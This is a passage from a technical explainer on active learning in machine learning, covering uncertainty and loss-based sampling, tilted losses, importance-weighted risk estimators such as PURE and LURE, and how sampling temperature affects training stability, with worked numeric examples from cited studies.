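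Mussmann and Liang built an example with four round clusters of points in a plane. The left and right clusters are positive and hold 20% and 30% of the points. The bottom and top clusters are negative and hold 40% and 10%. Any straight line misclassifies at least one cluster, so the error rate has four local minima, at about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Logistic regression trained on a random sample has an error rate of about 20%. Uncertainty sampling started from two labelled points, one per class, and ended near one of the four minima, depending on which two points it started with. Its error rate could therefore be half or double that of random sampling.

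Liu and Li used the same clusters to test the equivalent loss. From the same starting parameters, they minimised the usual loss, minimised the equivalent loss, and ran uncertainty sampling on a stream of ten million points. Uncertainty sampling ended at the same boundary as minimising the equivalent loss, not the one from minimising the usual loss.

This explains a puzzling result in the first paper on the method. Mussmann and Liang point out that for six of Lewis and Gale's ten text categories, a classifier trained on 999 selected headlines had a higher average F-score than one trained on all 319,463. The full training set gives a better estimate of the usual loss, but people evaluate the final classifier with a different measure.

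Uncertainty sampling rarely beats training on all the data. Mussmann and Liang ran logistic regression on 22 real datasets with seed sets of 2 to 7,000 examples, 2,860 runs in all. On most datasets, uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than random sampling for most seed sizes. Both the average error and its spread fell a lot as the seed set grew. A large random seed set starts the search near the solution that ordinary training would reach.

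### When the classes overlap

Uncertainty sampling can miss the best boundary even when there is only one. Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning*, studied points on a line with two classes. Their classifier estimates the mean of each class and puts the boundary halfway between them. The most uncertain point is always the boundary, so they label a point exactly there in each round.

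Each new label pulls the mean of its class towards the boundary. The interval between the two means therefore only shrinks, and Penzel and colleagues prove that it shrinks to a single point. If the classes don't overlap, a point on one side of the true boundary always gets the label of that side, so the interval always contains the true boundary. If they do overlap, a few unlucky labels can pull one mean past the true boundary, and the interval never contains it again.

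In 1,000 simulated runs with overlapping bell curves, the chance that the true boundary was still inside the interval kept falling over 500 labels, and it fell faster with more overlap. In another test, which started with three labels per class, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling when the classes were separate. When the classes overlapped, it was slightly better for the first few labels and then worse, because different runs settled on different boundaries. Selecting from a pool of 25,000 points gave nearly the same results.

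Penzel and colleagues suggest that this may help to explain poor results with deep networks, whose last layer resembles a logistic regression. That seems doubtful, because selection changes the distribution of inputs within each class, which their classifier estimates, but not the probability of a label given the input, which logistic regression estimates.

### Selecting by loss

Suppose the program could select by expected loss instead of uncertainty. Let L(x) be the model's loss at input x, averaged over the possible labels, and let π(L(x)) be the chance of selecting x, where π is an increasing function. *On the Convergence of Loss and Uncertainty-based Active Learning Algorithms* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2023) shows that the equivalent loss is then Π(L(x)), where Π is the integral of π. This follows from the chain rule, since the gradient of Π(L) is π(L) · ∇L.

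If the chance of selecting an input is proportional to its loss L, Π(L) is proportional to L². An input with a loss of 0.5 then counts 100 times as much as one with a loss of 0.05, instead of ten times. Π gets steeper as the loss grows, so if L is convex, Π(L) is too. Selecting by loss therefore avoids the extra local minima that selecting by uncertainty can create.

Haimovich and colleagues prove stronger convergence guarantees when a straight line separates the classes with a wide enough gap. In that case, if training uses the squared hinge loss, the bound on the average loss after n examples is proportional to 1/n. The expected number of labels grows no faster than √n, so seeing 100 times as many examples requires only about ten times as many labels. The guarantees are weaker for data that no line separates. When the chance of selection equals the probability that the model gives to the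 wrong class, part of the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples. The rest of the bound depends on the lowest value of the equivalent loss and doesn't shrink.

Adaptive-weight sampling keeps the selection rule but changes the step size. The program selects each example with probability π, and when it selects one, it divides the step size by π. On average, this cancels the effect of selection on the update, much as an importance weight does. Under a rule due to Polyak, the average step size is proportional to the example's loss divided by the squared length of its gradient, up to a cap. For smooth convex losses, the gap between the average loss and its limit then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, provided that π isn't too small. That limit is the lowest possible loss only if a single set of parameters minimises the loss on every example.

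Haimovich and colleagues trained logistic regression on six datasets in one pass through the data, measuring the loss on each example before training on it. Ordinary loss-based selection learned faster than random selection on five of the six, and adaptive-weight sampling was faster still on most of them. These comparisons used the true loss, which is unknown before labelling. The results were similar when they replaced it with an estimate from a random forest trained on the labels so far. They tuned each method's settings separately on the same loss they reported, which a project with few labels can't do.

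When the labels are already known, the same idea can speed up ordinary training. *Data-Efficient Training by Evolved Sampling* (2025) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, weighting each example by its current loss gives a faster convergence rate than weighting all examples equally.

### A softmax over the losses

Selecting by loss through a softmax gives an equivalent loss with a simple formula. Let L_i be the loss on example i, and select it with probability q(i) = exp(L_i / T) / Σ exp(L_j / T). The expected gradient is Σ q(i) · ∇L_i. Now take the function

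R_T = T · log[ (1/N) · Σ exp(L_i / T) ]

Differentiating the logarithm in R_T puts Σ exp(L_j / T) in the denominator, and differentiating each exponential gives exp(L_i / T) · ∇L_i / T in the numerator. The factor T cancels, leaving Σ q(i) · ∇L_i. So training on examples selected this way is, on average, gradient descent on R_T. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) calls R_T the tilted loss and writes it with the coldness t = 1/T.

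The tilted loss approaches the average loss as T grows and the largest single loss as T falls to zero. When T is high but finite, it is roughly the average plus 1/(2T) times the variance of the losses, so it penalises a model that does well on most examples and badly on a few.

The 1,000-example pool shows how fast the change happens. The table uses the second classifier from the previous section, with its losses of 0.05, 0.5 and 1.5 on the easy, medium and hard examples. The last column adds a complication, in which an annotator gives one easy example the wrong label and its loss rises to 3.0:

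| T | Tilted loss | Share of draws from hard examples | Share taken by the mislabelled example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.105 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 14% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 89% | 99% |

With loss-based sampling at T = 0.2, one wrong label in 1,000 dominates training almost completely. Uncertainty sampling avoids this because it selects examples before their labels are known, and the model is fairly sure about the mislabelled one. At the same temperature, uncertainty sampling neglects confident predictions that disagree with the label, while loss-based sampling concentrates on them, whether the model or the label is wrong.

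The tilted loss has a second meaning. By the algebra that produced the softmax rule for scores, it equals the largest value, over all ways q of spreading probability over the pool, of

Σ q(i) · L_i − T · KL(q ‖ u)

Minimising R_T therefore trains the model against an adversary that reweights the pool to maximise the average loss minus a penalty of T for each nat of divergence from uniform. This is called distributionally robust optimisation. It makes sense if the deployment data may contain more of the hard cases than the pool does, but we don't know which ones.

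One can also give the adversary a fixed budget and let it use any q whose KL divergence stays below that budget. *RAD-TFM* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, proves that the worst q is again a softmax with exactly one matching temperature, as long as the budget is too small to put all the probability on the largest losses. In the pool above, before the labelling mistake, a budget of 0.29 nats corresponds to T = 0.5 and one of 3.8 nats to T = 0.2. The matching temperature depends on the losses, so it changes as the model learns. A fixed budget may be easier to choose than a fixed temperature, because it directly sets how large a shift the model should withstand.

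The same construction works for groups of examples. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) uses it to decide which tasks an agent practises, replacing the loss with the gap between the agent's return and a target return. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies it to groups of prompts and shows that, with B groups, the smooth version differs from the true worst case by at most T · log B, which is 0.21 for eight groups at T = 0.1.

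### Batches and single examples

Computing the softmax requires the loss of every example in the pool, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Computing it within a random batch is faster, but *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues, 2025) explains that this minimises the average of the separate batches' tilted losses instead of R_T. In the 1,000-example pool, about 35% of random batches of 100 contain no hard examples, so the softmax within those batches can't give hard examples any weight. Larger batches reduce the error.

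Gladin and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a variant that caps each example's weight. With their parameter ρ set to 0.01, the cap is 100 times the uniform share, so the mislabelled example above could get at most 10% of the training weight instead of 99%. Their version also gives correct gradients on average from small batches, though for a slightly different objective, which approaches the tilted loss as ρ shrinks.

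With batches of one, the shortcut fails because a softmax over a single example always gives it a weight of one, which turns the tilted loss back into the ordinary average. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, fix this by dropping the logarithm. They minimise T · exp(L / T) for each example as it arrives, which multiplies its gradient by exp(L / T). Averaged over the whole population, this quantity is minimised by the same parameters as the tilted loss, since the logarithm doesn't change which value is smallest. But without the softmax's denominator, the weights can become very large. In their regression test, Yıldırım and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times smaller than for ordinary training.

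In that test, 90% of the points were scattered around one line and 10% around a parallel line four units higher. With T = 2, the fitted line moved away from the main group towards the outliers. A negative temperature makes a point's weight fall as its loss rises. With T = −2, the fitted line stayed close to the main line and was more accurate than the one from ordinary training.

In a second test, the model had to find the unusual 10%. T = 5 found more of them but raised more false alarms, and T = −5 missed about half. Both tests were small simulations with simple linear models, but they show that whether training should favour high-loss or low-loss examples depends on whether the high-loss examples are mistakes in the data or the cases that matter most.

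## Deciding whether to reweight the selected examples

Training on selected examples as though they were a random sample minimises the equivalent loss, not the average loss over the population. Importance weights can undo this by multiplying each example's loss by a factor that is larger for examples the program was unlikely to select, so the few easy examples in the training set stand in for the many that the program passed over. The weights take almost no time to compute, but they make the training objective noisier. In experiments they have helped simple models, but have made no difference to neural networks or made them slightly worse.

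### Weights in a stream

In the stream setting, the program accepts each example x with a known probability π(x) and divides the loss on each accepted example by π(x). An example with a 10% chance of acceptance gets a weight of 10, because on average the program discards nine others like it for each one it accepts.

Each example then contributes π · (L/π) + (1 − π) · 0 = L on average. The sum of the weighted losses, divided by the number of examples seen, including the discarded ones, therefore equals the population risk on average. This holds for any acceptance rule that never sets π to zero.

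Farquhar and colleagues trace reweighting in active learning to Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford's *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2009) and a few later papers, all of which deal with streams, where examples arrive one at a time. According to Kalkanli and colleagues, the 2009 method works only with simple two-class models.

### Why the same weights fail in a pool

Suppose the program draws M examples from a pool of N, one at a time and without replacement. Let q_m be the probability with which it picked the m-th example, given the earlier picks, and L_m the loss on that example. The obvious weight is

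w_m = 1 / (N · q_m)

This weighting works for the first draw, where w · L averages out to the pool's average loss. On later draws the average is too low. The program can't draw the same example twice, so w_m · L_m averages out to the total loss of the examples still in the pool, divided by N, and that total leaves out the examples already labeled.

Under uniform selection, for example, the m-th draw has weight (N − m + 1)/N, which falls from 1 for the first draw to nearly zero for the last example in the pool. Labelling the whole pool and using these weights would give about half of the true average loss. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, the estimate is about 5% too low. The shortfall is usually larger under uncertainty sampling, because it tends to select high-loss examples first.

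Drawing with replacement, which Ganti and Gray proposed in 2012, would avoid the problem by making the pool behave somewhat like a stream. But the program then redraws examples that already have labels, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that training on duplicates is wasteful or impossible, depending on the setting.

### PURE and LURE

Farquhar and colleagues' first remedy adds the missing examples back. For the m-th draw, take

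a_m = w_m · L_m + (1/N) · Σ L_t

where the sum runs over the examples drawn before the m-th. The first term estimates the contribution of everything that was still in the pool, and the second is the known contribution of everything that had left it. Together they equal the population risk on average. The plain unbiased risk estimator, PURE, is the average of a_1 to a_M. Collecting the terms that belong to each example gives the m-th one a total weight of

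1/(N · q_m) + (M − m)/N

Under uniform selection, every example should count equally, but PURE gives early examples more weight than late ones. If the whole pool is labeled, the first example selected has a weight of almost 2 and the last a weight of almost zero.

The levelled unbiased risk estimator, LURE, removes this effect. It also averages the a_m, but gives later ones slightly more weight, and the weight on the m-th example becomes

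v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [ 1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1 ]

The fraction 1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) is the example's probability under a uniform draw from the remaining pool, divided by its actual selection probability. Subtracting 1 gives the correction, which is positive for examples that were less likely to be selected than under a uniform draw and negative for those that were more likely. The factor (N − M)/(N − m) shrinks the correction as labels accumulate, and the correction reaches zero when the whole pool is labelled. The weight at each position in the sequence has an expected value of 1, and under uniform selection every weight equals 1.

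Here are the weights for the first of 100 draws from the pool of 900 easy, 90 medium and 10 hard examples, at T = 0.2:

| Group | Chance of drawing one particular example | w | PURE weight | LURE weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.06% | 1.76 | 1.86 | 1.68 |
| Medium | 0.42% | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Hard | 1.09% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Average over draws | | 1 | 1.10 | 1 |

The LURE weights depend on M, so the program has to recompute them in every round. If the loop continues to 500 labels, the weight of an easy example from the first draw falls from 1.68 to 1.38. For a batch drawn with Gumbel noise, sorting the noisy totals gives the order of the draws, and each q_m follows from the softmax over the examples remaining at that draw.

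Both estimators are right on average for any function not fitted to the selected examples. For LURE, this is true only of the total, not each term. With the second classifier's losses of 0.05, 0.5 and 1.5, the first term averages 0.13 against a true risk of 0.105, and later terms offset the excess. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that LURE varies less from run to run than PURE, as long as the weighted losses don't become more variable during the run.

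### Top-K selection leaves nothing to reweight

The proofs require every example left in the pool to have some chance of selection. If the program ignores a set of examples, both estimators come out too low by that set's share of the pool's total loss. In the example pool, a rule that never draws easy examples would miss 0.045 of the true risk of 0.105.

Top-K is an extreme case because at each step it selects one example with probability 1 and all others with probability 0. Putting q = 1 into the LURE formula for the top 100 examples gives an estimated risk of about 0.04, which is far too low, while the plain average gives 0.6, which is far too high. No choice of weights can fix this, because the labels contain no information about the other 900 examples.

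Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to give every example a chance of being selected. One is to turn the scores into softmax probabilities and sample from them. The other is to pick uniformly at random with a small probability ε and otherwise take the top-scoring example. The second option limits the weights because each example's chance is at least ε/N, so w is at most 1/ε, or 10 when ε is 0.1.

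A softmax at a very low temperature satisfies the requirement but is of little use. At T = 0.05, the first draw from the example pool picks one of the 900 easy examples about once in 1,800 tries, and that example's weight w is about 1,600. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the weighted estimates also became more variable as selection came closer to top-K.

### The price in variance

The effective sample size measures how much precision uneven weights cost. For weights w_1 to w_M it is

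(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which equals M when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single example dominates. If we ignore the shrinking of the pool, 100 weighted draws are worth about 62 uniform ones at T = 0.2 and about 12 at T = 0.1. At the lower temperature, fewer than ten of the 100 draws are easy examples, and they have 90% of the total weight between them.

The formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for any link between weight and loss, which can make weighted estimates far more or far less precise. If the program could draw each example with probability proportional to its loss, the weight would be inversely proportional to the loss, and w · L would be the same for every example. Farquhar and colleagues prove that PURE and LURE would then both equal the pool's average loss exactly, after any number of draws. Nobody can sample this way before seeing the labels, but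 sampling with good uncertainty scores partly approximates it.

The table gives the variance of one weighted draw, relative to one uniform draw, when the aim is to estimate the second classifier's risk. The last column uses the variation in which the classifier is 98% sure of the wrong answer on 50 of the easy examples, with a loss of 3.9 on each:

| T | Effective sample size per 100 draws | Relative variance, losses in line with scores | Relative variance, 50 confident mistakes |
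|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62 | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 0.41 | 9.9 |

When the losses follow the scores, weighted sampling beats uniform sampling at both temperatures, by a factor of about 100 at T = 0.2. That factor overstates the advantage, because all the losses within a group are equal here. With 50 confident mistakes in the pool, weighted sampling is worse than uniform sampling at both temperatures, because the program seldom finds a mistake, and when it does, it multiplies the loss by 1.8 or 9.5. So the weights remove the bias from confident mistakes but add noise.

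Farquhar and colleagues found that the plain average had the lowest variance of the three estimators in their linear regression, where the selection rule preferred points far from those already selected. With a neural network and BALD scores, the variances were similar and LURE's was the lowest.

### What happened when people trained with the weights

Farquhar and colleagues then trained models with each estimator as the objective. In linear regression, PURE and LURE both gave a lower population risk than the plain average, and even with few points the fitted line was almost as good as one fitted to the whole pool. The plain average overweights the unusual points that selection tends to pick, which tilts the line towards them.

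The experiment with a neural network on unbalanced, noisy digits started from ten random images and added one at a time. After every third image, separate copies of the network were trained on the same data with the three objectives, and the whole process was repeated 45 times. The networks trained with PURE or LURE had slightly higher test loss and somewhat lower accuracy than those trained with the unweighted objective, and the difference was significant. The weighted objectives also gave similar or slightly worse results on clothing images, on a balanced version of the digits, and with dropout as the approximation to Bayesian inference. Using LURE in the selection loop as well didn't change these findings.

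In 2025, Kalkanli and colleagues repeated the comparison on handwritten digits using entropy scores, and the network again did worse with Farquhar and colleagues' correction than with ordinary training.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and in 2021 researchers usually trained them from scratch in such experiments. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about fine-tuning a large pretrained model on a few hundred selected examples.

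### Do the two biases cancel?

Farquhar and colleagues use overfitting bias to explain why a more accurate objective with no more variance produces a worse network. They define this bias as the true risk of a trained model minus the LURE estimate on its own training examples. It is usually positive, since a model fits its training data better than new data. Active learning bias usually has the opposite sign, because hard examples are more likely to be selected. If the two biases are similar in size, they roughly cancel, so removing only the active learning bias leaves the overfitting bias uncorrected.

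Their measurements fit this account. For linear regression, the overfitting bias was too small to cancel much of the active learning bias. For the network on digits, the two biases were similar in size and opposite in sign. On clothing images, the overfitting bias was much larger, so the active learning bias hardly mattered.

However, comparing the sizes of the two biases doesn't establish that their cancelling helps training. Training minimizes the loss, so if the plain average were too high by 0.3 for every setting of the parameters, the best setting would be the same. The cancelling helps only if selection moves the minimum in a direction that counteracts overfitting.

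Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation on a network that overfits less. A depth uncertainty network makes a prediction after every layer and averages them, weighting each depth by how well it explains the data. A prior that favours shallow depths keeps the model simple while it has few labels. If LURE failed because of cancelling, it should help this network as it helped linear regression.

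The experiments used nine regression datasets, mostly added 20 labels per round at T = 0.1, and repeated every run 40 times. LURE removed the active learning bias, as expected. The network overfitted less than one with dropout, and on at least some datasets its overfitting bias was much smaller than its active learning bias. But training with LURE made practically no difference to the test loss.

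Murray and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on splitting expected squared error into squared bias and variance. Overfitting on a small dataset is part of the variance, which adds to the error whatever the sign of the bias, so the two can't cancel. Weights reduce the bias but raise the variance, and for a flexible network these two changes in error may be about equal. A straight line can be fitted stably with only a few points, so the extra variance adds little to its error. They also suggest that a difference in temperature may play a part, but the extreme setting they cite from Farquhar and colleagues was used for the neural network, not the linear regression.

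This is also a hypothesis, but it explains both sets of results, whereas cancelling explains only one. Another reason may be that a flexible model has less to gain from reweighting. As the previous section explained, selection doesn't change the best prediction at each input, only the compromise a restricted model has to make between inputs. A network that can fit all of its training examples hardly has to compromise, so reweighting has little to correct.

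### Correcting only part of the way

The selected examples can be partially reweighted. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, raise each importance weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 all the weights are 1, and with λ = 1 the correction is complete. Intermediate values of λ reduce the largest weights most, which lowers the variance but leaves some of the bias.

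Under softmax selection, the exponent has a simple meaning. The weight is proportional to 1/q, so an example's average influence on training is proportional to q · (1/q)^λ. Since q is proportional to exp(s/T), that equals

exp( (1 − λ) · s / T )

up to a constant. Partial weighting therefore trains the model on the mix of examples that an unweighted draw at temperature T/(1 − λ) would have given. This is what happens to the first draw from the example pool at T = 0.1:

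| λ | Effective sample size per 100 draws | Easy / medium / hard share of the training weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% / 52% / 39% |
| 0.5 | 33 | 51% / 38% / 11% |
| 1 | 12 | 90% / 9% / 1% |

The middle row has the same mix as unweighted selection at T = 0.2, but only a third of the effective sample size. Raising T is better if someone knows before selecting examples that they want a milder shift. Weights are useful for labels that already exist.

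Zhang and colleagues point out that the best exponent λ depends on the noise, the size of the shift and how wrong the model is, which are usually unknown. Earlier work chose a single λ using a statistical criterion or weighted cross-validation. Their method fits the model with several exponents and averages the results, with averaging weights chosen from the data. They prove that when the model is wrong and the sample is large, the average does about as well as the best possible combination. When the model is right, a suitable penalty moves the average towards λ = 0. This is desirable because every exponent then leads to the same parameters as the sample grows, and the unweighted fit has the least variance. The theory covers linear models with independent training examples, so it doesn't carry over directly to an active learning loop.

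*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the variance another way, by learning a compact representation that keeps what is needed to predict the label and computing the importance weights from that. Some of the variation in ordinary importance weights may have nothing to do with the label. If the training photographs are darker than the target ones but brightness doesn't affect the class, correcting for brightness adds noise and removes no bias. Across six datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants compared. In active learning, part of the difference between two examples' scores comes from the random seed. Averaging the weights of examples that the model represents almost identically might help by removing some of that noise, though this extrapolates from the paper's setting.

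### Changing the selection so that the weights stay small

Changing how examples are selected can also avoid extreme weights. *Active Learning under Label Shift* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) considers a pool whose class proportions differ from those in the data the model will be used on, although each class looks the same in both. Its example is a bird classifier for New York trained on images from Google, where the species occur in different proportions than in New York.

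They combine two corrections. Importance weights have good theoretical guarantees but a high variance when the shift is large. Selecting more examples of the scarce classes avoids large weights, but the program has to rely on predicted classes, so it introduces some bias. The two are suited to opposite cases, as two small examples with 100 labelled images show:

- The labelled set has 10 puffins and 90 tanagers, and the target is half of each. Weighting requires factors of 5 and 0.55. Labelling 80 more puffins would also fix the proportions.
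- The labelled set has 50 of each, and the target is 10% puffins and 90% tanagers. Weighting needs only 0.2 and 1.8, but fixing the proportions with labels would take 400 more tanagers.

Collecting more labels works better than weighting when a class is rare in the labelled data, but weighting works better when the class is rare in the target. Zhao and colleagues therefore select examples to move the labelled data towards a "medial distribution", usually one with equal classes, and then weight them to match the target. Suppose the pool has 10% puffins and the target has 90%. Correcting the whole difference with weights leaves an effective sample size of 12 per 100 labels. If selection first balances the classes, the remaining weights leave 61.

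The method estimates the weights from the classifier's pattern of mistakes on labelled data and its predictions on unlabelled target data, so it doesn't need target labels. With a version for batches and uncertainty sampling, common active learning methods needed up to 60% fewer labels on two datasets of small images and one of North American birds. However, the method addresses a mismatch between pool and target that uncertainty sampling didn't cause.

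Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sample Selection Through Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Deep Learning*, derived the best selection probabilities for training with inverse weights. For logistic regression with a correct model, they are proportional to √(p(1 − p)) times a factor that measures how unusual the input is, where p is the predicted probability. If two inputs are equally unusual, one with a 50% prediction is 3.6 times as likely to be selected as one with a 98% prediction, compared with 19 times in the example pool at T = 0.2.

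When applied directly to deep networks, the rule could do worse than random selection. It selected too many uncertain examples from sparse regions of the data, where a wrong model does the most damage. Capping the scores, so that all examples above a threshold were equally likely to be selected, solved the problem, and the capped version beat the other methods on image and text datasets. Inverse weights alone did not make it safe to strongly prefer uncertain examples.

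Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, also change the selection, for Bayesian experiments with a wrong model. They split the squared error into three parts. Let f* be the true function, f̄ the best function the model can represent and f̂ the one it learned. Then

E[(f̂ − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2 · E[(f̄ − f*) · (f̂ − f̄)]

The first part is the error of the best available model, which the choice of data doesn't affect. The second is the error from learning the wrong member of the model family. The third is negative if these two errors tend to point in opposite directions, so they can offset each other, though they are not the two errors that Farquhar and colleagues described.

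For linear least squares, the third part is always zero. When the line y = βx is fitted to y = x² between 0 and 1, the unavoidable error is 0.0125. Training only on the lower half of the inputs adds 0.0469, and the total error is the sum of the two. Weights can't help here because inputs in the upper half had no chance of being selected.

Tang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error that is proportional to the largest importance weight, meaning the largest ratio of an input's probability in the target data to its probability in the training data. In the example pool, this weight is 1.8 at T = 0.2 and 9.5 at T = 0.1. Top-K selection has no finite bound. Their selection rule favors inputs that are informative, resemble the target data and are likely to push the model's error in the direction opposite to its built-in error. With wrong models, it performed better than rules based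 on only information, only resemblance or both.

### Putting the selection rule into the likelihood

Kalkanli and colleagues don't reweight anything. They argue that ordinary training treats the labelled examples as independent even though each choice depended on the earlier labels. Their objective adds the log-probability of the selections to the usual log-likelihood:

Σ log P(y | x, θ) + Σ log P(x selected | earlier data, θ)

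For softmax selection, the second term is the score divided by T, minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. On handwritten digits the denominator hardly changed during a run, so its logarithm was dropped. This leaves the usual objective plus 1/T times the sum of the labelled examples' uncertainty scores.

With 100 labels and entropy scores, this improved accuracy over ordinary training by a relative average of 6% for batches of one, 8.6% for batches of five and 10.5% for batches of ten. On the news dataset, with softmax selection and one label per round, accuracy rose from 47% to 55%. The gains with least-confidence scores were smaller, between 1.6% and 5%. The extra computing time averaged under two minutes per run.

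The theoretical argument is doubtful. Kalkanli and colleagues let the selection probabilities vary with the θ they are fitting, whereas MacKay's algebra treats them as constants. The program computed these probabilities with the parameters it had at the time, so they give no further information about which θ is true.

The gains may have a simpler cause. With entropy scores, the additional term rewards the model for being unsure about its own training examples. At T = 1, for a yes-or-no example that the model could otherwise fit perfectly, the best probability to give the correct answer is about 78% instead of 100%. This strongly discourages overconfidence, which is useful with 100 labels however they were chosen. Kalkanli and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training and with LURE. Adding the same term to training on randomly selected examples would show how much of the gain comes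 from selection.

### When to use weights

LURE is the right estimator for evaluating a finished model on actively selected labels. The model was not trained on those labels, so there is no overfitting, and the plain average of the losses can be several times too high. The main risk is a large weight on a rare confident mistake. A moderate T, or drawing some examples uniformly, limits that weight.

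Whether to use weights in training depends first on whether the model can fit its labelled examples almost perfectly without them. If it can, as most neural networks can, the evidence so far favours training without weights, and T is the better way to control the shift. If it can't, as with a straight line or a logistic regression on a few features, weights are likely to help, provided that the effective sample size is at least roughly half the number of labels. Below that, a λ of about 0.5 is a sensible compromise, or the next round can use a higher T.

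Farquhar and colleagues expect LURE to have a larger effect on highly imbalanced data, since selection can make unlikely examples common in the training set. Whether to correct for this depends on the goal. If the model should do well on average over data like the pool, the weights are appropriate. If a rare class matters as much as a common one, the weights would reduce the influence of the extra rare examples, which the project probably wants. If the deployment data will have different class proportions from the pool, weighting to match the pool corrects toward the wrong distribution. It then makes more sense to balance the classes during selection and use weights only for any remaining mismatch.

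All of these corrections except class weighting need the probability with which the program selected each example. That probability depends on the scores of the whole remaining pool at that moment, which are hard to reconstruct after the model has changed, so the program should store the probability with the label.

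## Setting the temperature: hard cases against stable training

Importance weights have little effect on neural networks, so the temperature T is usually the main control over the selection shift. A low T gives the model more hard cases to learn from but can make training unstable.

### Four kinds of instability

"Unstable" can mean at least four things, each of which has a simple measurement:

- Spread across seeds is the standard deviation of the final test score over runs that differ only in their random numbers.
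- Oscillation is the up-and-down movement of the loss on a fixed random sample that the model never trains on.
- Forgetting means that the model loses something it had learned. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022), a forgetting event is a drop in accuracy on an example between two consecutive updates.
- Collapse means that the program keeps choosing the same few examples. Loshchilov and Hutter (2015), in *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, measure it by the number of different examples among the last N selections, where N is the size of the dataset.

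Uniform selection produces some of each, so the numbers only mean something next to those from a uniform run.

Strictly speaking, collapse can't happen in active learning, because each example leaves the pool once it is labelled. It can happen in a closely related setting, where all the labels are known and the program chooses examples for every training step, usually by their current loss. Most temperature experiments use this setting, so their results only partly apply to active learning.

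### How a low temperature causes them

Suppose a dataset has two equally large groups, with average losses of 0.6 and 0.5, and the program samples groups by a softmax over these losses with temperature T. At T = 1, the harder group gets 52.5% of the draws. At T = 0.01, it gets practically all of them, because it is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn. If training on that group lowers its loss to 0.5 while the neglected group's loss rises to 0.6, practically all the draws at T = 0.01 switch to the other group. At T = 1, only five percent of the draws shift. A low T therefore turns small changes in loss into large changes in the training data, which can make the loss on each group swing back and forth.

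This feedback can also be helpful. *Trustworthy Deep Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) proves that, with loss-based sampling of this type, a fall in one example's loss never lowers the other examples' chances of selection. Sampling therefore shifts away from examples the model has learned, provided that the losses are up to date. Recomputing every loss after every step takes too much computation, so programs usually store each example's last known loss, which can be very old for an easy example. Loshchilov and Hutter quote a 2007 warning by Geoffrey Hinton that "a case that used to be easy might have developed a large gradient" while the program was not selecting it.

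The pool of 900 easy, 90 medium and 10 hard examples shows how long the program can ignore an example. This table assumes that the scores stay fixed and that the program can draw the same example repeatedly:

| T | Different examples in 1,000 draws | Average wait between draws of one particular easy example |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (uniform) | 632 | 1,000 draws |
| 0.2 | 490 | 1,800 draws |
| 0.1 | 190 | 9,500 draws |
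| 0.05 | 87 | 1.6 million draws |

At T = 0.05, the model almost never trains on the easy examples again, so nothing stops it from forgetting them, and the program wouldn't detect this if it happened.

Neglecting easy examples isn't always harmful. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) found that removing the examples a network never forgot did not hurt its accuracy on new data. It also found that mislabeled examples were forgotten more often than others, so an example the model keeps getting wrong may be worth leaving out. But finding the examples that are never forgotten requires training on all the data first.

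The spread across seeds grows at a low T because small random differences between runs strongly affect which examples each model trains on. Two runs with different random starting points rank the pool differently, so strict selection gives them different training sets. Each run's training set affects its next ranking, so the runs can drift further apart. They can also end in different local minima, because a neural network's training loss isn't convex.

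### Experiments with several temperatures

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Perfect Data?*, provide the clearest evidence that T can be too low. They trained networks to assign each pixel of a street scene to one of 19 classes, such as road or pedestrian. The training images came from a computer game and an image generator, and the five test sets were real photographs. They scored the networks by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over classes.

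Their program kept a moving average of each training image's loss, updated it every 50 steps, and sampled images using a softmax over these averages with temperature T. Selection was random at first and became mostly loss-based partway through training. The score was 31.24% at T = 0.01, rose to a peak of 48.58% at T = 1, and fell gradually as T increased to 10.

Kim and colleagues report two scores for the same method without loss-based sampling, 48.10% in one table and 47.51% in another, although the two setups appear to be the same. The best temperature therefore gained only about 0.5 to 1.1 points, while T = 0.01 lost around 17. They attribute the drop at T = 0.01 to the program concentrating on the hardest images and neglecting the rest. They don't report the spread between runs at that temperature, so the result shows that training went badly but not which kind of instability was responsible.

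Adding loss-based sampling also involved a trade-off that the average doesn't show. It raised the mIoU by 1.89 points on the two test sets with night-time or bad-weather scenes but lowered it by 0.46 points on the three ordinary ones. Selection at T = 1 was probably quite mild, since each type of weather and lighting made up about 20% of the draws over all of training.

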